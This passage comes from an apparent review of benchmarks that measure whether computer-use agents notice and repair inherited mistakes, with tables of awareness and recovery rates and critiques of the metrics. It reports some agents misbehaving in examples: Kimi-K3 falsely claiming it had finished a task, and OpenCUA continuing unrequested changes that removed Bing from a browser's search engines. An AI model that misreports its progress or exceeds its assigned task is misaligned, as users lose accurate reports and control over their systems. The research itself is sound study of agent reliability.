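The results at depth 0 are hard to interpret because Bu and colleagues describe that depth in two ways. In one description, the agent takes over immediately after the wrong action. In the other, the history contains only correct steps, so there would be nothing to notice or repair. This problem doesn't affect the results from depth 1 onward, and every agent still recovered less often at depth 5 than at depth 1. Bu and colleagues suggest that the later steps move the computer further from the goal and that the faulty history misleads the agent.

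GPT-5.1 detected about as many errors alone as it did with Jedi-7B, but at depth 1 it recovered from only 16.5% of them alone, compared with 44.2% with Jedi-7B. Bu and colleagues attribute the difference to Jedi-7B, the separate model that finds controls. An agent that clicks inaccurately may correctly identify what went wrong and still fail to fix it, and it would also fail many tasks that contained no earlier mistake.

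GUI-Owl-7B recovered more often than it acknowledged an error, even at depth 5. This shows that an agent can recover without a written acknowledgement in its first thought, though Bu and colleagues call awareness a prerequisite for recovery. GUI-Owl may have noticed some errors later. It may also have taken the right next step without mentioning the wrong one.

A high awareness rate isn't always a good sign, because the test doesn't separately measure false alarms. An agent that began every takeover by writing that its last step was wrong would score very well.

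### Which mistakes agents recovered from

Bu and colleagues sort the original mistakes into 11 types, and one mistake can belong to several types. They give recovery rates for each type but not awareness rates. The last column shows the average for their baseline agents.

| Mistake | Runs with this label | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Typed the wrong text | 21 | 45.4% |
| Chose the wrong control | 64 | 43.1% |
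| Took an action that had no effect | 68 | 42.6% |
| Missed the intended control | 105 | 35.2% |
| Skipped a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% |
| Used an unsuitable shortcut or command | 50 | 23.1% |
| Lacked knowledge of the software | 31 | 22.9% |
| Entered a wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
| Misunderstood the task | 23 | 16.7% |
| Worked on the wrong file, column or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
| Failed to stop | 13 | 11.1% |

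Agents recovered from choosing the wrong control more than three times as often as from working on the wrong file, column or slide. A likely reason is that a wrong button often opens something unexpected, while a formula in the wrong column looks much like one in the right column. But when agents didn't recover, the rates don't show whether they missed the mistake or noticed it and failed to fix it. The tasks in which the two kinds of mistake occurred may also differ in difficulty.

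The wrong-control category probably includes some clicks that missed their target. In Bu and colleagues' example, an agent trying to set double line spacing in Word repeatedly clicked buttons next to the right one.

Agents recovered least often from failing to stop. In one browser task, the agent had to prevent a website from opening at startup. The replayed steps had already done this and then made unnecessary changes. OpenCUA took over and continued making them, removing Bing from the list of search engines. A RoTS model instead returned to the startup settings and confirmed that the website was gone.

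### Training and advice

Agents can learn to notice more of their mistakes. Bu and colleagues trained the same small model on different sets of 100,000 examples. Training on human demonstrations alone gave an awareness rate of 15.6%. Replacing a tenth of them with examples of people reflecting on their own mistakes raised the rate to only 17.2%, but examples of recovery from agents' mistakes raised it to 26.6%. The reflections apparently helped most when the mistakes resembled those the model would make.

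Too many training examples of reflection made the agent worse. In a related experiment, success on OSWorld was 21.4% when a tenth of the training data involved reflection, but 14.8% when three-tenths did, which was lower than with no reflection at all. Bu and colleagues also describe a shopping task in which a page loaded incompletely. A RoTS model took it for the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from that page.

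Bu and colleagues had one model review the history of a failed attempt and lessons from other attempts at the task, then tell Qwen3-VL-Plus how to recover. This advice raised its recovery rate only from 42.9% to 46.1%. Unless the advice was usually poor, most of these cases must have involved some obstacle besides failure to notice the error.

### Mistakes that stay hidden for longer

OSWorld tasks are short, so they leave little time for a mistake to spread. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) joins shorter tasks into long workflows on a fictional office worker's computer, with up to 17 applications. The result of one part becomes the input to another, so an early error can affect everything after it. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to place the user's usual order with the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. It failed to open his order history at step 3, but the error became clear only at step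 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

Hu and colleagues collected 619 failed runs from six agents and created 2,250 takeover points, from 0 to 25 steps after the mistake. Each agent then resumed its own failed runs without a warning and could take up to 100 more steps. It saw only the 20 latest screenshots, so when it resumed 25 steps after the mistake, it could no longer see the screenshot from the moment of the mistake.

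A language model judged awareness from the agent's first three passages of reasoning. The model received a human description of the mistake and counted any recognition of a problem in the earlier work, even a different one, but not general caution. Hu and colleagues report that their judge of task completion agreed with people on 93.8% of 80 tasks, but they report no such check for the awareness judgments.

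In the table, each cell gives the awareness rate and then the completion rate that Hu and colleagues call Pass@3, both in percent.

| Agent | 0 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 21.0 / 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 27.3 / 0.0 |
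| Kimi-K3 | 13.9 / 11.6 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 15.0 / 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7 / 6.4 | 28.3 / 6.1 | 30.3 / 4.4 | 30.4 / 3.7 | 32.7 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.8 / 1.2 | 21.4 / 0.0 | 23.9 / 0.0 | 18.5 / 0.0 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 15.6 / 0.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 26.1 / 0.9 | 20.4 / 0.0 | 22.4 / 0.0 | 14.1 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 0.0 | 19.4 / 0.0 |

Hu and colleagues define Pass@3 as success in at least one of three runs, but their other figures are inconsistent with that definition. One agent passed more than 31% of its single runs whether or not it noticed the error, while no agent's Pass@3 is above 25.5%. Success in at least one of three runs can't be rarer than success in a single run. The figures would make sense if Pass@3 meant success in all three, which is how Hu and colleagues describe it in one passage.

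#### Distance from the mistake

Between 20 and 25 steps, awareness rose for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 while completion fell. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents can see the consequences of a mistake more easily as time passes, but have more trouble tracing its cause once the relevant screenshot is gone.

This explanation is plausible, but the samples for these two agents are small. GPT-5.5 had 69 takeover points across all six distances, and Opus 4.8 had 139. Opus's three completion rates above zero each match a single success, among 22, 19 and 13 cases, so its fall from 7.7% to zero may represent one case. The three open-source agents had between 571 and 683 takeover points each and showed no common rise in awareness with distance. EvoCUA's completion rate did fall, from 6.4% immediately after the mistake to 2.3% at 25 steps.

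The cases also change with distance, because Hu and colleagues left out any takeover point later than the step at which the mistake became explicit in the original run. The mistakes at 25 steps are therefore ones that stayed hidden for a long time, and they may have been harder from the start. GUI-RobustEval gives better evidence that recovery gets harder with distance, at least over the first few steps.

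This rule also affects how to interpret a low awareness rate. Of the 602 mistakes that became explicit during a run, 361 did so only at the final step. An agent that took over earlier often had to recheck old work to find the problem, so an awareness rate of 20% doesn't mean that it ignored plain evidence 80% of the time.

#### Noticing without repairing

On average, the six agents passed 15.6% of runs when they noticed the inherited error and 12.2% when they didn't. Each agent did at least slightly better when it noticed. This may partly be because mistakes that are easy to see may also be easy to fix. According to Hu and colleagues, agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

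Agents that solved more tasks didn't always notice more of their own errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the original short tasks but noticed at most 18.5% of its errors, while OpenCUA-72B solved 5.1% and noticed up to 26.1%. This comparison may be unfair, because a strong agent's remaining mistakes may be subtler. But Hu and colleagues also trained a smaller model on examples of recovery and gave it Kimi-K3's failures. That model solved only 24.5% of the short tasks, yet it noticed more of these failures than Kimi-K3 did at the four earliest takeover points, so some of the errors Kimi-K3 missed were detectable.

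Training improved awareness much more than completion. On failures by Hu and colleagues' starting model, average awareness rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, while Pass@3 rose from 0.2% to 1.9%.

Two agents missed their mistakes in different ways. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to create five events with guests in a shared web calendar. Instead, it clicked accurately on the computer's local calendar program and created all five events there. The events appeared on the screen, so the agent would have had to reread the instruction to realise it was in the wrong program. EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command that never reached the terminal. The screen showed an empty prompt, but the agent wrote that the command was still running and waited 96 times in a row.

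The agent misread a control in the calendar run, but most of the mistakes counted in the awareness rates were of other kinds. Choosing the wrong control made up 7.3% of the labelled causes, and missed clicks made up 6.0%. Hu and colleagues don't report awareness separately for either.

### Time spent on checking and repair

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that verification accounted for 9.8% of agents' activity, and recovery and repair together for less than 7%. Recovery made up under 2% of Claude Opus 4.7's activity and repair about 3%, while each made up close to 3% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. MiniMax M3 had the highest shares, but both were below 5%.

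The researchers conclude that agents devote too little effort to correcting their own mistakes. That fits the low completion rates and the audit by Dong, Ma and colleagues, in which poor checking was a common cause of failure. But the share of time spent on repair doesn't show what share of errors agents left unrepaired. If an agent repairs R errors in a run of n steps, and each repair takes k steps on average, then

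repair share = R · k / n

This formula doesn't include the total number of errors. Suppose an agent repairs five errors in a 300-step run, and each repair takes three steps. Its repair share is 5% whether it made only those five errors or made 50 and left 45 unrepaired.

A low repair share can therefore mean that an agent ignores its mistakes, makes few of them or fixes them quickly. Opus 4.7 did less repair than MiniMax M3 and completed about three times as many tasks, so more repair isn't necessarily a sign of a better agent. Similarly, the 9.8% for verification doesn't show whether agents checked the steps that mattered, such as submitting a form, or only harmless clicks.

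### From separate counts to decisive actions

Suppose researchers counted each of the three marks of a decisive wrong action separately and found that 90% of wrong actions had no exploration before them, 80% had no written doubt and 95% had no question to the user. These invented percentages wouldn't give the exact share of wrong actions that were decisive, meaning those that lacked all three.

Exploration came before 10% of the actions, doubt before 20% and a question before 5%. If no action had more than one of these, 35% had at least one and the remaining 65% were decisive. If every action with exploration or a question also had written doubt, only 20% had any of the three and 80% were decisive. With a, b and c as the shares that lacked exploration, doubt and a question, the decisive share D must satisfy

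max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ D ≤ min(a, b, c)

Multiplying the three shares gives 68.4%, but this assumes the marks are independent. An unsure agent is probably also more likely to explore or ask, which would move the true share towards 80%.

The range is much wider when the shares are lower. If each were 60%, the decisive share could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The range is also wide if we know only that agents asked no question before 98% of wrong actions, because the decisive share could then be anywhere from zero to 98%.

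The formula also works only if all three shares describe the same wrong actions. Researchers can't combine the rate of questions from a shopping test, the rate of exploration from an office test and the rate of doubt from a phone test. To get one figure instead of a range, they would have to check each wrong action for questions, exploration and doubt, then count the actions that show none of them.
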